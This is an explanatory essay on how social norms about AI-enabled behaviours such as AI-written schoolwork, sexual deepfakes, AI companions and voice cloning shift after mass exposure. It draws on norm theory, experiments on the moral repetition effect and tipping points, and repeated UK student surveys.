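# How social norms about AI-enabled behaviours change after mass exposure

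## What a norm is and when these AI behaviours became common

Social norms are the informal rules by which people in a group judge one another's conduct. Nobody enacts them, and the penalties for breaking them run from gossip to ostracism. They can change within a generation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of smoking in public, which people used to do without asking but which was fast becoming unacceptable when the entry went online.

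Between 2017 and 2023, companies and hobbyists released generative AI tools, which produce text, pictures or speech on request. These tools let anyone with a phone do four things that had been rare. People could make sexual deepfakes, which are synthetic sexual images or videos of a real person. Below, the term covers only those made without consent, since the dispute is about those. People could also turn to a chatbot for company, emotional support or romance. Students could hand in work written by an AI. Anyone could clone a voice, which means synthesising speech or song in a particular person's voice.

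People do not always come to accept what they see often. Smoking was one of the most familiar habits in 1960, but it later became less socially acceptable. To find out what happened with the four AI behaviours, we need to know what a norm is, what counts as exposure to a technology, and what surveys can measure.

### What the student thinks, and what she thinks the others think

A student could hand in an essay written by a chatbot. Her personal attitude is her own view of whether this is wrong. The descriptive norm is what people on her course think the others do, and the injunctive norm is what they think the others approve or disapprove of. These can conflict, so she may see nothing wrong with handing in the chatbot's essay, believe that half the course does it, and still expect her friends to think less of her if they found out.

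*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) made standard the distinction between descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, and injunctive norms, which concern what most people approve of. In one experiment, the researchers put handbills under the windscreen wipers of cars in a hospital garage and watched whether the 139 returning drivers dropped them. When the floor was covered in litter, 41% did, compared with 11% when it was clean. Among drivers who had just seen one of the researchers' helpers drop a handbill, the figures were 54% and 6%. The researchers' interpretation is that the helper drew drivers' attention to the floor, and so to what most others had done there. On the clean floor, seeing someone litter seems to have reminded drivers that others didn't, although the difference between those who saw the helper litter (6%) and those who did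 not (14%) was too small to be statistically reliable. People presumably disapproved of littering equally on both floors, so their behaviour followed the descriptive norm.

The philosopher Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), goes further and asks what has to be true of people's beliefs and preferences for a social norm to exist at all. There are four conditions. Applied to the student:

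- Contingency: she knows there is a rule against handing in text she did not write, and that it covers this essay.
- Empirical expectations: she believes that enough of the others follow it.
- Normative expectations: she believes that enough of the others think she ought to follow it, and may penalise her if she doesn't.
- Conditional preference: she prefers to follow the rule provided both of those expectations hold.

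(Bicchieri keeps the phrase "descriptive norm" for fashions and the like, which people follow on empirical expectations alone. Cialdini's wider sense fits the surveys on AI better, and it is the one used here.)

The fourth condition makes norms fragile. Suppose two students compete for the same grade and there is no norm. Each most prefers to hand in AI text while the other does honest work, then for both to work honestly, then for both to hand in AI text, and least prefers to work honestly alone. Whatever the other does, each does better with AI text, so both hand it in and get their third choice. *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (Bicchieri, 2014) starts from this prisoner's dilemma to explain what a norm changes. Once each student prefers honest work as long as the other does it too, joint honesty becomes the best outcome and cheating alone drops to third. Joint cheating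 is still stable because honest work alone remains the worst outcome. Which of the two stable outcomes a course settles into depends on what its students believe about each other, so the norm can collapse even if no student changes her mind about whether cheating is right.

*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) surveyed undergraduates at Middlebury College, a small selective college in Vermont. Some of them called bans on AI unfair because students who obey lose out to those who use it in secret. In *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (2026), about 30% of participating software engineering students selected peer norms as a reason for using AI in ways they thought their course rules did not allow.

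Bicchieri contrasts social norms with moral norms, which people follow whatever others do. People may accept "everyone else does it" as an excuse for not paying dues, but not from a soldier who has killed prisoners. Bicchieri concedes that the line between the two kinds of norm is debatable, but the distinction suggests how norms about AI might change. If the rule against AI essays is a social norm, news that everyone is using AI to write essays should weaken it. If people regard a sexual deepfake as an injury to the woman in it, news that everyone is making deepfakes should have much less effect.

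### Why most surveys do not measure norms

Pollsters usually ask about personal attitudes. They tend to measure acceptability, either as the share of respondents who call a stated use acceptable or as its mean rating on a scale. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) polled 1,054 full-time undergraduates in the UK in December 2025. Of these, 15% said it was acceptable to put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, and 12% said they had done so. These figures measure an attitude and a behaviour, but not what the students thought their classmates did or would approve of.

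Students overestimate their classmates' use of AI most when the conduct is suspect. At Dartmouth College, 17.0% of students draft essays with AI, but they believe that 63.4% of their peers do, according to a survey by Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon that Contractor and Reyes cite. The figures are much closer for using AI to explain difficult concepts (66.4% and 72.3%), which few people object to. Middlebury students also guessed well about the use of AI for schoolwork in general. They estimated that 64.5% of their peers used it regularly, and 62.0% reported using it at least occasionally.

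That pattern could mean that students overestimate how much others cheat or that they hide their own cheating, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The Hechinger Report raised both possibilities about a survey of 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago, in which 60% said they used AI and 90% thought the average student did. If shame keeps people from admitting that they use AI, change is harder to track, because a fall in shame will show up as a rise in reported use.

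A related error is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately hold one view and wrongly think that most others hold another. In a 1970s study, every landlord interviewed was willing to let to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords were. Such a mistake can keep a norm in place for years, and the norm can then weaken quickly once people learn what others really think. The Dartmouth gap is about what others do rather than what they approve of, so it is not evidence of pluralistic ignorance in this strict sense. Detecting that requires asking each person both what they approve of and what they think others approve of, which few surveys on AI do.

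Parents can also disapprove of AI and still want it for their children. When Bursztyn, Imas and Jiménez-Durán (2025) told parents about possible harms of unstructured AI use by children, the parents came to think worse of AI and more of them wanted schools to ban it, but their demand for it for their own children did not change. The economists attribute this to social pressure, since parents don't want their own child to fall behind the rest, even when they would prefer that nobody had the tool.

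### Hearing of it, meeting it, using it

"Exposure" can mean hearing of a behaviour, meeting it among people one knows, or doing it oneself. Our student heard of AI essays when she read a news story about them, met one when a partner on a group project pasted in a paragraph from ChatGPT, and used the technology when she typed in her own essay question. Most of a population may have been exposed in one of these ways while few have been exposed in another. Mass exposure is the period after which most of a population has been exposed in at least one way, and its effects depend on which. Hearing of a behaviour is enough for the moral repetition effect, the finding that people judge a wrongdoing slightly less wrong when they have seen its description before. Meeting a behaviour among friends affects the descriptive norm, and using it gives a person a reason to excuse it.

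The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has the best-known survey series on chatbots in general. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report that 72% of US adults had heard at least a little about chatbots in August 2024 and 87% had by February 2026. The share using them rose from 33% to 49% over the same period. The share using ChatGPT was 18% in July 2023, 23% in early 2024, 34% in early 2025 and 44% in February 2026.

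AI use spread fastest in schoolwork. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and teachers were finding essays it had written that same winter. At Middlebury, the share of students using AI rose from 9.4% before spring 2023 to 82.7% by autumn 2024. In Stephenson and Armstrong's UK study, 94% of undergraduates had used generative AI to help with assessed work. Nearly all students, then, have used AI for their studies, but still only a minority admit to handing in its text unedited.

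**AI companions** are older than ChatGPT. The companion app Replika appeared in 2017, and Character.AI, where users chat with invented personalities, opened to the public in September 2022. Most people have heard of AI companions but have not used them. In February 2026, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among the UK undergraduates, 15% used AI "for friendship, company, advice or tackling loneliness". This figure is not directly comparable with the 4% because it covers a younger group and a wider range of uses.

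The word "deepfake" comes from the name of a Reddit user who posted face-swapped pornographic videos of actresses in late 2017. Reddit closed the forum within months. An app that undressed women in ordinary photographs followed in 2019; its maker withdrew it after a few days, but imitators replaced it. In January 2024, sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread on the social network X and drew tens of millions of views. This was probably the first time a large public saw such images rather than only hearing about them. General surveys of AI use give only a loose upper limit on how many people make them. In the US, 24% of adults say they create or edit images or videos with chatbots, and only a fraction of them can be making sexual images of real people.

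**Voice cloning** was a laboratory demonstration until about 2017 and a consumer product from January 2023, when the start-up ElevenLabs opened its service. That April, an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with imitations of Drake and the Weeknd. In January 2024, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the primary. Among the UK undergraduates surveyed, 22% had used AI to generate images, video or audio in the academic year, but an unknown share of them had cloned voices. The middle stage is especially hard to date for voice cloning because listeners do not notice a good clone.

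### What a survey can and cannot detect

A one-off survey measures an attitude or behaviour at one moment and lets researchers compare groups. If it finds that young people are more tolerant of AI essays than older people, researchers can't tell from it whether today's young people will stay that way.

A repeated cross-section, in which pollsters ask a new sample the same question each time, shows how opinion in a population changed but not which people changed their minds. If acceptability rises by ten points, one person in ten may have started to accept the behaviour, or three in ten may have started while two in ten stopped. It may also be that nobody changed their mind, and people with different views joined the population as others left (cohort replacement). This happens quickly among students, since about two-thirds of those on a three-year degree will have left in two years.

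Only a panel study, which surveys the same people more than once, can show individuals changing their minds. However, respondents drop out, and answering the same questions repeatedly may affect how they think about the subject. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, but the figures above compare totals from different samples, so they should be read as repeated cross-sections.

All of this assumes that surveys keep asking the same question, and with AI they often haven't. In 2024 Pew asked "Have you ever used" a chatbot, put the question only to people who had heard of chatbots, and counted the rest as non-users. In 2026 it asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would be a user under the 2024 wording but probably not under the 2026 wording, so the rise from 33% to 49% would understate the growth. Asking everyone could have had the opposite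 effect, by adding a few users who had told Pew they knew nothing about chatbots. A 16-point rise is too big for that to explain, so the growth is real, but its exact size is uncertain.

A survey result can appear to change over time when the group being counted changes. In Pew's 2026 data, 10% of all adults use chatbots for emotional support, as do 20% of chatbot users. Comparing one year's figure for all adults with the next year's figure for chatbot users could suggest that use had doubled even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

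Stephenson and Armstrong warn readers about their own series for a similar reason, since they and their predecessor added answer options every year, and students may spread their answers differently across a longer list. The polling firm also changed after the 2024 edition. Contractor and Reyes drew the Middlebury adoption curve from a single survey, run between December 2024 and February 2025, that asked current users to recall when they had started, so the curve can only rise. It also counts students who had tried AI and stopped, 6.0% of the total, as never having adopted it.

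With these cautions in mind, we can ask three questions about each behaviour. How quickly does its acceptability change once most people have heard of it, encountered it or used it, and does approval increase at all? Which groups change their views first, and do the others follow? How accurately did forecasters predict the change in public judgement?

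## Experiments on repetition and perceived commonness

A survey can follow acceptability from year to year, but it cannot show that exposure caused a change, because the people who encounter a behaviour are often different from those who don't. Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment by randomly assigning what each person sees and how often. Few of the relevant experiments are about AI. Most use news headlines, games played for money or invented names for faces. Their results still matter for AI essays and sexual deepfakes because they bear on general explanations of how exposure affects moral judgement, and those explanations lead to opposite forecasts.

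### Four accounts of what exposure does

Suppose a woman reads, for the tenth time this year, that boys at some school have used an app to make nude pictures of a classmate.

Someone who reads about the same wrong again may be less upset than she was the first time. If people judge wrongs partly by how angry they feel, her judgement will soften as her anger wears off. The same would happen with any wrong she reads about often enough, however harmful it is.

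She may instead conclude that many boys do this. People tend to treat what is common as permitted, so her approval would depend on how common she thinks the behaviour is, however many stories she has read. One article with a striking statistic could raise her approval as much as ten stories without one, and an article showing that the behaviour is rare would lower it again.

But repeated exposure may also increase condemnation if a later story reveals the harm, for example when a girl describes having to change schools. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) test a related but broader theory against survey trends on 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They propose that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty drive changes in moral norms. If so, a behaviour can become more common and less accepted at the same time.

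Experience may also teach people to distinguish between uses of AI. A student who has had a chatbot explain a proof, and has watched a classmate paste in a whole essay from one, has a better basis for judging each use than someone who has only heard of "AI cheating". Approval should then rise for some uses and fall for others, and an average over all uses could hide both changes.

Some evidence suggests that people judge each use of AI separately. In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2026), 589 Americans rated 100 applications. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the applications were. In an earlier version of the study, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), experience with an application was associated with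 greater acceptance of it, and the perceived qualities accounted for about 44% of that association on average. Familiarity may therefore increase acceptance partly by changing what people think a use is like. However, the ratings come from a single survey, and people presumably try the uses they already find acceptable, so acceptance could lead to experience instead.

All four processes could operate in the same person and partly cancel each other out. Only experiments that vary one at a time can separate their effects.

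### Reading about the same wrong again

More experiments support the dulling account than any other. In *Misinformation and Morality*, Effron and Raj (2020) showed 138 Americans six fake political headlines four times each, asking questions such as how funny each one was. After a break, they told participants that everything they were about to see was false, then asked how wrong it would be to publish each of the six old headlines and six new ones. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is most wrong, the old headlines averaged 66.37 and the new ones 70.44. Participants found the old headlines no more accurate than the new ones, so belief does not explain the gap.

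In a second experiment with 796 people, one earlier viewing was enough to produce a smaller gap. A later experiment left out the warning that the headlines were fake. The gap there was 4.6 points, but it fell to 2.0 when the researchers controlled for how accurate, likeable and popular people thought each headline was. Participants also had to pick four of the twelve headlines to pass on to later participants. On average, 2.25 of the four were headlines they had seen before, compared with 2 expected by chance.

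These participants judged the act of spreading a false story, which is closer to forwarding a deepfake than to making one. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) extended this work to the wrongdoing itself in seven experiments with 3,301 people. The cases included hypothetical and real business misconduct and various everyday wrongs. Again, people judged an act less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it.

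In the experiments above, participants made their judgements minutes after the first reading. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested the effect outside the laboratory by texting 607 American adults headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. For 15 days, participants received five headlines a day, two hours apart, and replied to say how interesting each one was. Each participant received eight false headlines, of which two appeared once, two three times, two seven times and two fifteen times. The rest were true. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the behaviour was in the eight false headlines and in eight new ones. The average rating was 79.40 for the headlines they had already received and 80.85 for the new ones.

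The online supplement to *Affective and Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* reports two further replications. In the first, with 1,003 UK adults, each repeat came from a different news outlet, as it would with a real scandal. The researchers asked only how unethical each act was, in case questions about anger revealed the study's purpose. Repeated wrongdoings scored 68.65 and new ones 70.52. In the second, with 807 people, the repeats were posts by different social media users.

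| Experiment | People | Earlier viewings | Old items | New items | Gap | d<sub>z</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron and Raj, first | 138 | 4 | 66.37 | 70.44 | 4.07 | 0.26 |
| Effron and Raj, second | 796 | 1 | 75.74 | 77.13 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| Effron and Raj, fourth | 296 | 4 | 52.80 | 57.43 | 4.63 | 0.28 |
| Pillai and colleagues | 607 | 1 to 15 | 79.40 | 80.85 | 1.45 | 0.12 |
| Supplement, news outlets | 1,003 | 2 | 68.65 | 70.52 | 1.87 | 0.11 |
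| Supplement, social media users | 807 | 2 | 72.58 | 75.67 | 3.09 | 0.15 |

The last column is the average gap divided by how much the gap varies from person to person. A value of 0.12 is small. If the gaps follow a bell curve, it means about 55 people in 100 rated the old headlines more leniently than the new ones and 45 rated them more harshly. Two ordinary surveys of 1,000 people each, a year apart, would usually miss a shift of a point and a half.

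Further repetition lowers wrongness ratings only a little. In the texting experiment, ratings fell by about 0.80 points for each unit on a logarithmic scale of viewings, or roughly half a point per doubling. Sixteen viewings instead of one would lower the rating by 2.2 points. If the same curve held for a thousand viewings, which nobody has tested, the rating would drop by about 5.5 points, from 81 to 75, and people would still condemn the act. For repetition alone to make sexual deepfakes acceptable, its effect would have to be many times larger than the one psychologists have measured.

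### Why anger is the suspect

Effron found that a repeated description provoked less negative feeling, and that people with weaker negative feelings judged less harshly. Participants told to judge by reason rather than emotion showed no repetition effect, which is the best evidence that repetition softens judgment by dulling emotion. An earlier test by Effron and Raj was less clear. The gap between ratings of repeated and new descriptions was 2.8 points among people told to follow their first instinct and 1.4 points among people told to think hard and write down reasons, but the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis.

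Participants in the texting experiment also rated how angry each act made them and how unusual it seemed. From these ratings, Pillai and colleagues estimated that about 0.97 points of the drop came through lower anger and 0.25 through the act seeming less unusual. Both figures come from mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect goes along with a change in a third variable but can't prove the order of events. A participant who had decided that an act wasn't so bad might report less anger as a result.

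If repetition softens moral judgement by dulling anger, anything that keeps people angry should prevent the softening. Brady and Effron (2025), in *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, argue that repetition from many sources also pushes people towards harsher judgement, because it suggests that the wrong is notorious. They call this the infamy inference. In most of their five experiments, with 3,939 people in all, the dulling effect was stronger, so repetition still softened condemnation. In one experiment, they told participants that each repeated wrong had drawn over a million negative reactions. Repetition still dulled participants' feelings, but they no longer judged the repeated wrongs more leniently.

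That result matters for the AI cases because the public often learned of them through outrage. Most people who heard about the Taylor Swift deepfakes in January 2024 learned at the same time that many others were appalled. Signs of spread can also raise alarm. *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes eight studies in which virality made a threat seem larger and increased expressions of outrage. So the number of times a story circulates is a poor guide to its effect on approval unless one also knows what reactions came with it.

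Effron is an author of every experiment in the table, but the effect has also been replicated independently. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) is a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected data. It used a newer and larger set of false headlines and clearly replicated the finding that repetition reduces condemnation. It also tested whether asking people to rate a headline's accuracy changes the effect, on the theory that people who aren't thinking about truth are less outraged by lies, but the evidence was insufficient to tell.

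The replication tested only fake news. All these experiments repeat one event, sometimes in different words, whereas someone following news about deepfakes reads about a new victim each time. The most important open question for AI-enabled behaviours is whether anger at a type of wrong wears off as anger at a single instance does.

### Believing a deepfake and approving of it

Repetition also makes claims seem truer, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the texting experiment, repeated headlines scored 51.12 for truth and new ones 47.33, though all were false.

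In *Social Media News Use Amplifies the Illusory Truth Effects of Viral Deepfakes* (2024), Ahmed, Bee and colleagues looked for the illusory truth effect with deepfakes by surveying 8,070 people in the United States and seven Asian countries. According to NTU Singapore's *Repeated exposure to deepfakes makes you more likely to believe their claims* (2025), participants saw a viral video in which Kim Kardashian appears to admit manipulating people online for money, and others of Mark Zuckerberg, Vladimir Putin and Tom Cruise. Those who had come across a video before were more likely to believe it. This difference was larger among people who got their news mainly from social media, and higher cognitive ability did not protect against it.

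The researchers did not control who had seen the videos before, so the study does not establish the university's headline claim that repeated exposure causes belief. People who had seen the videos may differ from those who hadn't, and someone who believed a clip at first sight may be more likely to remember it. An experiment on still images partly addresses this problem. Tel Aviv University's *TAU study highlights risks of using AI in visual media* (2025) describes how Grinfeld and colleagues showed people a mixture of real photographs and AI-generated pictures, then showed them again among new ones. People were more likely to judge the repeated pictures real, whether they were photographs or AI-generated. The effect was stronger among participants who were generally sceptical.

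None of this measures approval. Viewers who believe the Kardashian video don't know that they are watching a deepfake, so they aren't judging deepfakes. If anything they think worse of Kardashian, and they may think worse of deepfakes too once they learn that one has fooled them. Belief and approval are even less closely linked for sexual deepfakes, since a viewer may know that the picture is fake and still enjoy it, or be disgusted by it. In the first of Effron and Raj's experiments, repetition softened condemnation without raising belief. In the texting experiment both changed, but the change in perceived truth accounted for only 0.08 points of the softening.

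### From "common" to "permitted"

Testing the second account requires changing how widespread a behaviour seems while keeping the number of encounters constant. Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) found that participants strongly associated "common" with "moral" in a test of automatic associations. When told that a behaviour was common, participants inferred that it was approved, and vice versa. They also confused commonness with approval in recall tasks.

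*The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* (Lindström, Jangard and colleagues, 2018) reports nine experiments on whether people judge common behaviour to be more moral. Participants watched others play a public goods game, in which each player receives money and decides how much to keep and how much to invest for the whole group's benefit. After each round, participants rated the choices as right or wrong and decided whether the player deserved a fine. The researchers varied how many players were generous or selfish. As Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) explains, participants always rated generosity above selfishness, but they rated either one as more moral, and less deserving of punishment, when most players did it.

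The experiments that bear most directly on AI are in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024). Across six studies, 2,671 people judged various behaviours before and after being told that either 20% or 80% of people did them. This design shows individuals changing their minds, whereas earlier work had mostly compared group averages.

- People who heard 80% came to see the behaviour as more approved of and more moral, and people who heard 20% as less so. The 80% figure moved them further.
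- They changed their idea of what other people consider moral more than they changed their own view. In the terms used here, the injunctive norm moved more than the personal attitude.
- They changed their minds more about fairness and convention than about harm or personal preference.

The last result fits Bicchieri's distinction between social and moral norms. It also supports the earlier forecast that news of widespread use should weaken the rule against AI essays much more than the rule against sexual deepfakes, because the first is largely a matter of fairness between students, while sexual deepfakes harm someone. Turning to a chatbot for company looks more like a personal preference. Approval of it should also depend little on how many people do it, because most people's tastes in company don't depend on what their neighbours do. Voice cloning varies by use, since a scam call in a daughter's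 voice is a harm, while a parody song is closer to a question of convention.

As described earlier, Dartmouth students guessed that far more of their peers drafted essays with AI than reported doing so. Universities could respond by publishing the true figure. But if hearing that a behaviour is common influences people more than hearing that it is rare, as the first result suggests, the correction may undo only part of the overestimate's effect.

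These are extrapolations. Deutchman and colleagues used familiar behaviours that people already had opinions about, and they measured what participants said they would do, which may differ from what they do. Experimenters have hardly begun to test the effect directly for AI, for example by telling a random half of a class that 20% of students hand in chatbot text, telling the other half 80%, and asking both how acceptable it is. The closest experiment, by Bursztyn and colleagues, varied the information parents received about harm and lowered their opinion of AI, as the third account predicts.

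Outside the laboratory, perceived commonness and approval do go together. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* draws on more than 35,000 people in 31 countries who rated eight questionable behaviours, such as cheating on taxes and casual sex, for how frequent and how justified they were. People who thought a behaviour was more frequent tended to find it more justifiable, and each person tended to be more lenient about the behaviours they thought were more frequent. These data can't establish the direction of influence, because someone who cheats on their taxes, for example, has reason to believe that cheating is both common and acceptable.

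### How a minority can tip a convention

If people approve of what is common and do what they approve of, a behaviour that becomes more common will gain approval and so spread further. Lindström and colleagues simulated populations of agents who use this rule of thumb and found that their norms were stable but could change suddenly. A slow rise in AI use might therefore leave a norm unchanged for years and then cause it to collapse.

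Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, produced such a collapse with real people. They recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's choice and did not know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

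Then the researchers added confederates who always used a different name. In groups where confederates made up less than 25% of members, on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. Between 72% and 100% of ordinary players had switched in groups with 25% to 27% confederates, and all had switched at 31%. The largest minority to fail was 21% of its group, and the smallest to succeed was 25%. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the one that failed.

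In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the data, each player remembers roughly the last twelve partners and uses the name that would have earned the most with them. If 15% of the group push the new name, the chance that they make up at least seven of someone's last twelve partners is under one in a thousand, but if 25% do, it is about one in seventy. A few players then switch, which makes the new name slightly more common for everybody else. More players switch as a result, and the change accelerates.

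The 25% threshold doesn't transfer readily to adoption figures for AI. Centola and colleagues warn against treating it as universal, and it depends on the set-up, for instance on how much players remember. More importantly, the players were choosing a name for a face, which has no right answer. Nobody objects to the new name on principle, and each player only wants to match their partner. The researchers simulated players with a bias towards the old name and found that the threshold rose only slightly, but a simulated bias is a weak stand-in for thinking that something is wrong.

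Of the AI behaviours, using AI to write essays is the most like the naming game. A course with a norm against AI text has two stable outcomes, as the prisoner's dilemma showed, so it could in principle tip from honesty to cheating. But a student usually can't see what her classmates did, so she has to guess, and her guess may be far too high. A course could therefore tip because of a mistaken belief, long before a quarter of its students were cheating. The students who use AI are also not a committed minority in Centola's sense, because they aren't campaigning for anything and many have reason to keep quiet. The analogy mostly fails for AI companions and sexual deepfakes, because a person can talk to a chatbot or make a fake picture without anyone else's cooperation. If a quarter of a group uses a companion app, that is no sign that the group's norms are about to change.

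### From fifteen days of headlines to years of exposure

The experiments on repetition used descriptions of wrongdoing, which Pillai and colleagues shortened to fit a text message and stripped of company names. Their participants had only heard of a wrong, and had not encountered it among friends or done it themselves. Doing it is likely to matter most, because a student who has handed in a chatbot's paragraph has a motive to excuse it that a reader of headlines lacks. A girl whose classmates have circulated a fake nude of her, however, has learned something about harm that she couldn't learn from a headline. Doing the wrong should therefore raise approval by more than the experiments suggest, while being harmed by it should lower approval.

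These studies also covered short periods. The longest ran for 15 days, and participants gave their judgements on the sixteenth. A softening of judgement that lasts a day might add up over five years or fade when the news moves on, and a logarithmic curve fitted to between one and sixteen viewings can't show which. The participants were adults recruited online, mostly in the US and the UK, while the people who first encountered AI essays and deepfakes were often at school.

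Finally, the experiments left out the scandals, school rules and criminal law that came with real exposure to AI behaviours, all of which can change judgement by themselves. The closest thing to a scandal was the million negative reactions in Brady and Effron's experiment, which were enough to cancel the softening. Law also seems to have its own effect. PsyPost's *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* covers four experiments in which people judged identical acts more wrong when they heard that the acts were illegal. One of these experiments also varied what local residents thought of the act, and legality still made a difference. Several governments banned sexual deepfakes while the public was still getting used to the word. Anyone reading survey trends from those years has to consider that the law was increasing condemnation while repetition may have been reducing it, and no experiment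 has yet tested the two together.

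## Repeated surveys on AI-written schoolwork

Repeated surveys can track approval over years, unlike an experiment that shows people the same headlines for a fortnight. The most useful series on schoolwork is from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, because it covers both what undergraduates have done with AI and what they consider acceptable. Kortext, a company that sells AI study tools, sponsors the series.

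HEPI has polled students three times and dates each wave by its year of publication. *Provide or punish?* (Freeman, 2024) reports the 2024 wave, which polled 1,250 undergraduates through the university admissions service UCAS in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The polling firm Savanta ran the later waves, surveying 1,041 full-time undergraduates in December 2024 for *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) and about as many a year later for Stephenson and Armstrong's report. Each wave is a new sample, so the series is a repeated cross-section.

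Students saw a list of ways to use generative AI in preparing assessed work. They ticked those they had ever tried and, in a separate question, those they would "typically consider" acceptable. The share who had used it in at least one way rose from 53% in 2024 to 88% in 2025 and 94% in 2026. Freeman called it "almost unheard of" for behaviour to change so much in a year. Some of this use is allowed, since some universities now encourage or require students to use AI in assessments.

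| Use of AI for assessed work (%) | Done it, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Acceptable, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining concepts | 36 | 58 | 61 | 66 | 63 | 58 |
| Summarising an article | 24 | 47 | 49 | 53 | 57 | 50 |
| Suggesting research ideas | 25 | 40 | 40 | 54 | 50 | 46 |
| AI text, edited by the student | 13 | 25 | 25 | 17 | 25 | 23 |
| AI text, edited with a digital tool | 5 | 18 | 17 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
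| AI text, unedited | 3 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| Average of the six | 18 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 37 | 36 |

The table has only the six uses that HEPI listed in every wave. Freeman's summary says that 18% of students in 2025 had put AI text "directly" into their work, but these students had first edited it with a digital tool. The figure for unedited text was 8%, so the 12% for 2026 is a rise from 8%, not a fall from 18%.

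### Approval of tutoring fell while approval of ghostwriting rose

Average approval across the six uses barely changed, from 33% to 36%. But students became less likely to approve of using AI as a study aid, most clearly for explaining concepts, and more likely to approve of handing in text it wrote. The gap between the most and least accepted uses shrank from 63 percentage points in 2024 to 43 in 2026.

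After three years with chatbots, students approved less of using them as tutors and more of using them as ghostwriters. This is surprising if experience teaches people to tell uses apart, which should have had the opposite effect on both.

Measured approval of AI tutoring has fallen, but it seems unlikely that students have turned against the practice. Most have now had a chatbot explain something to them, and 38% say that their university provides AI tools.

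A more mundane explanation is that HEPI's list of uses grew, from six in 2024 to seven in 2025 and nine in 2026. The percentages on its charts add up to an average of 2.0 approved uses per student in 2024, 2.7 in 2025 and 3.1 in 2026. Students ticked more options in 2026 than in 2025, but each option got a smaller share of the ticks. A student who once ticked "suggest ideas for research" to cover any kind of brainstorming can now tick "structure my thoughts" or "search the internet" instead.

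Approval of unedited text rose from 6% to 15% in the same year, even though a longer list should have reduced it too, so the evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall.

Careless answering is a more serious worry. People who tick boxes at random push rare answers up and common ones down, which would narrow the gaps between uses much as happened here. HEPI also moved from UCAS to a commercial pollster after the first wave, which may have changed how carefully people answered. But the big jump came between two waves run by the same firm, and random ticking should also have raised approval of student-edited text, which instead fell from 25% to 23%.

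The share of students who called none of the listed uses acceptable also fell, from 15% in 2024 to 5% in 2025 and 4% in 2026. Most of that drop coincides with the change of pollster, so part of it may reflect who answered. It also coincides with the year in which use spread fastest, and these data are not enough to separate the two effects.

By the standard HEPI used in 2024, cheating with AI at least tripled in two years. In 2024 Freeman reported that 5% of students put AI text into assessments without editing it personally, and Freeman's press release, *New HEPI Policy Note finds more than half of students have used generative AI*, described them as "likely to be using AI to cheat". In the 2026 survey, 17% had used AI text that they edited with a digital tool and 12% had used it unedited. Some students probably ticked both, so the comparable figure is between 17% and 29%.

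### Why use caught up with approval

Stephenson and Armstrong summarise the series by the average gap between the share of students who accept a use of AI and the share who have tried it. This gap was 16 percentage points in 2024, 6 in 2025 and 4 in 2026.

The calculation is simple. In 2024 the gap was 30 points for explaining concepts, 29 each for summaries and research ideas, 4 for text the student had edited, 2 for text a digital tool had edited and nothing for unedited text. These average 15.7. The later figures also come out right if one ignores the sign of each gap, so that a use which more students have tried than accept counts the same as one which more accept than have tried. (That the chart labels reproduce HEPI's averages is also a useful check on the labels, since the reports state few of the later approval figures in their text.)

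The average covers a different set of uses each year, but that alone does not explain why the gap narrowed. On the six uses common to all waves, the gap also fell, from 15.7 points to 5.0 and then 3.3. Nearly all of the narrowing came from use, which rose by 16 points on average while approval rose by 2.

Stephenson and Armstrong suggest that this is the ordinary time lag in adopting a technology. In 2023, students had heard of these tools and had views on them, but many had not yet tried them. The share using them then rose to match the share who approved. If that is right, the surveys are evidence against the simplest account of exposure, in which people try something and then come to accept it. Most students who would come to accept AI as a tutor seem to have accepted it already.

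There are reasons not to lean on the convergence too heavily.

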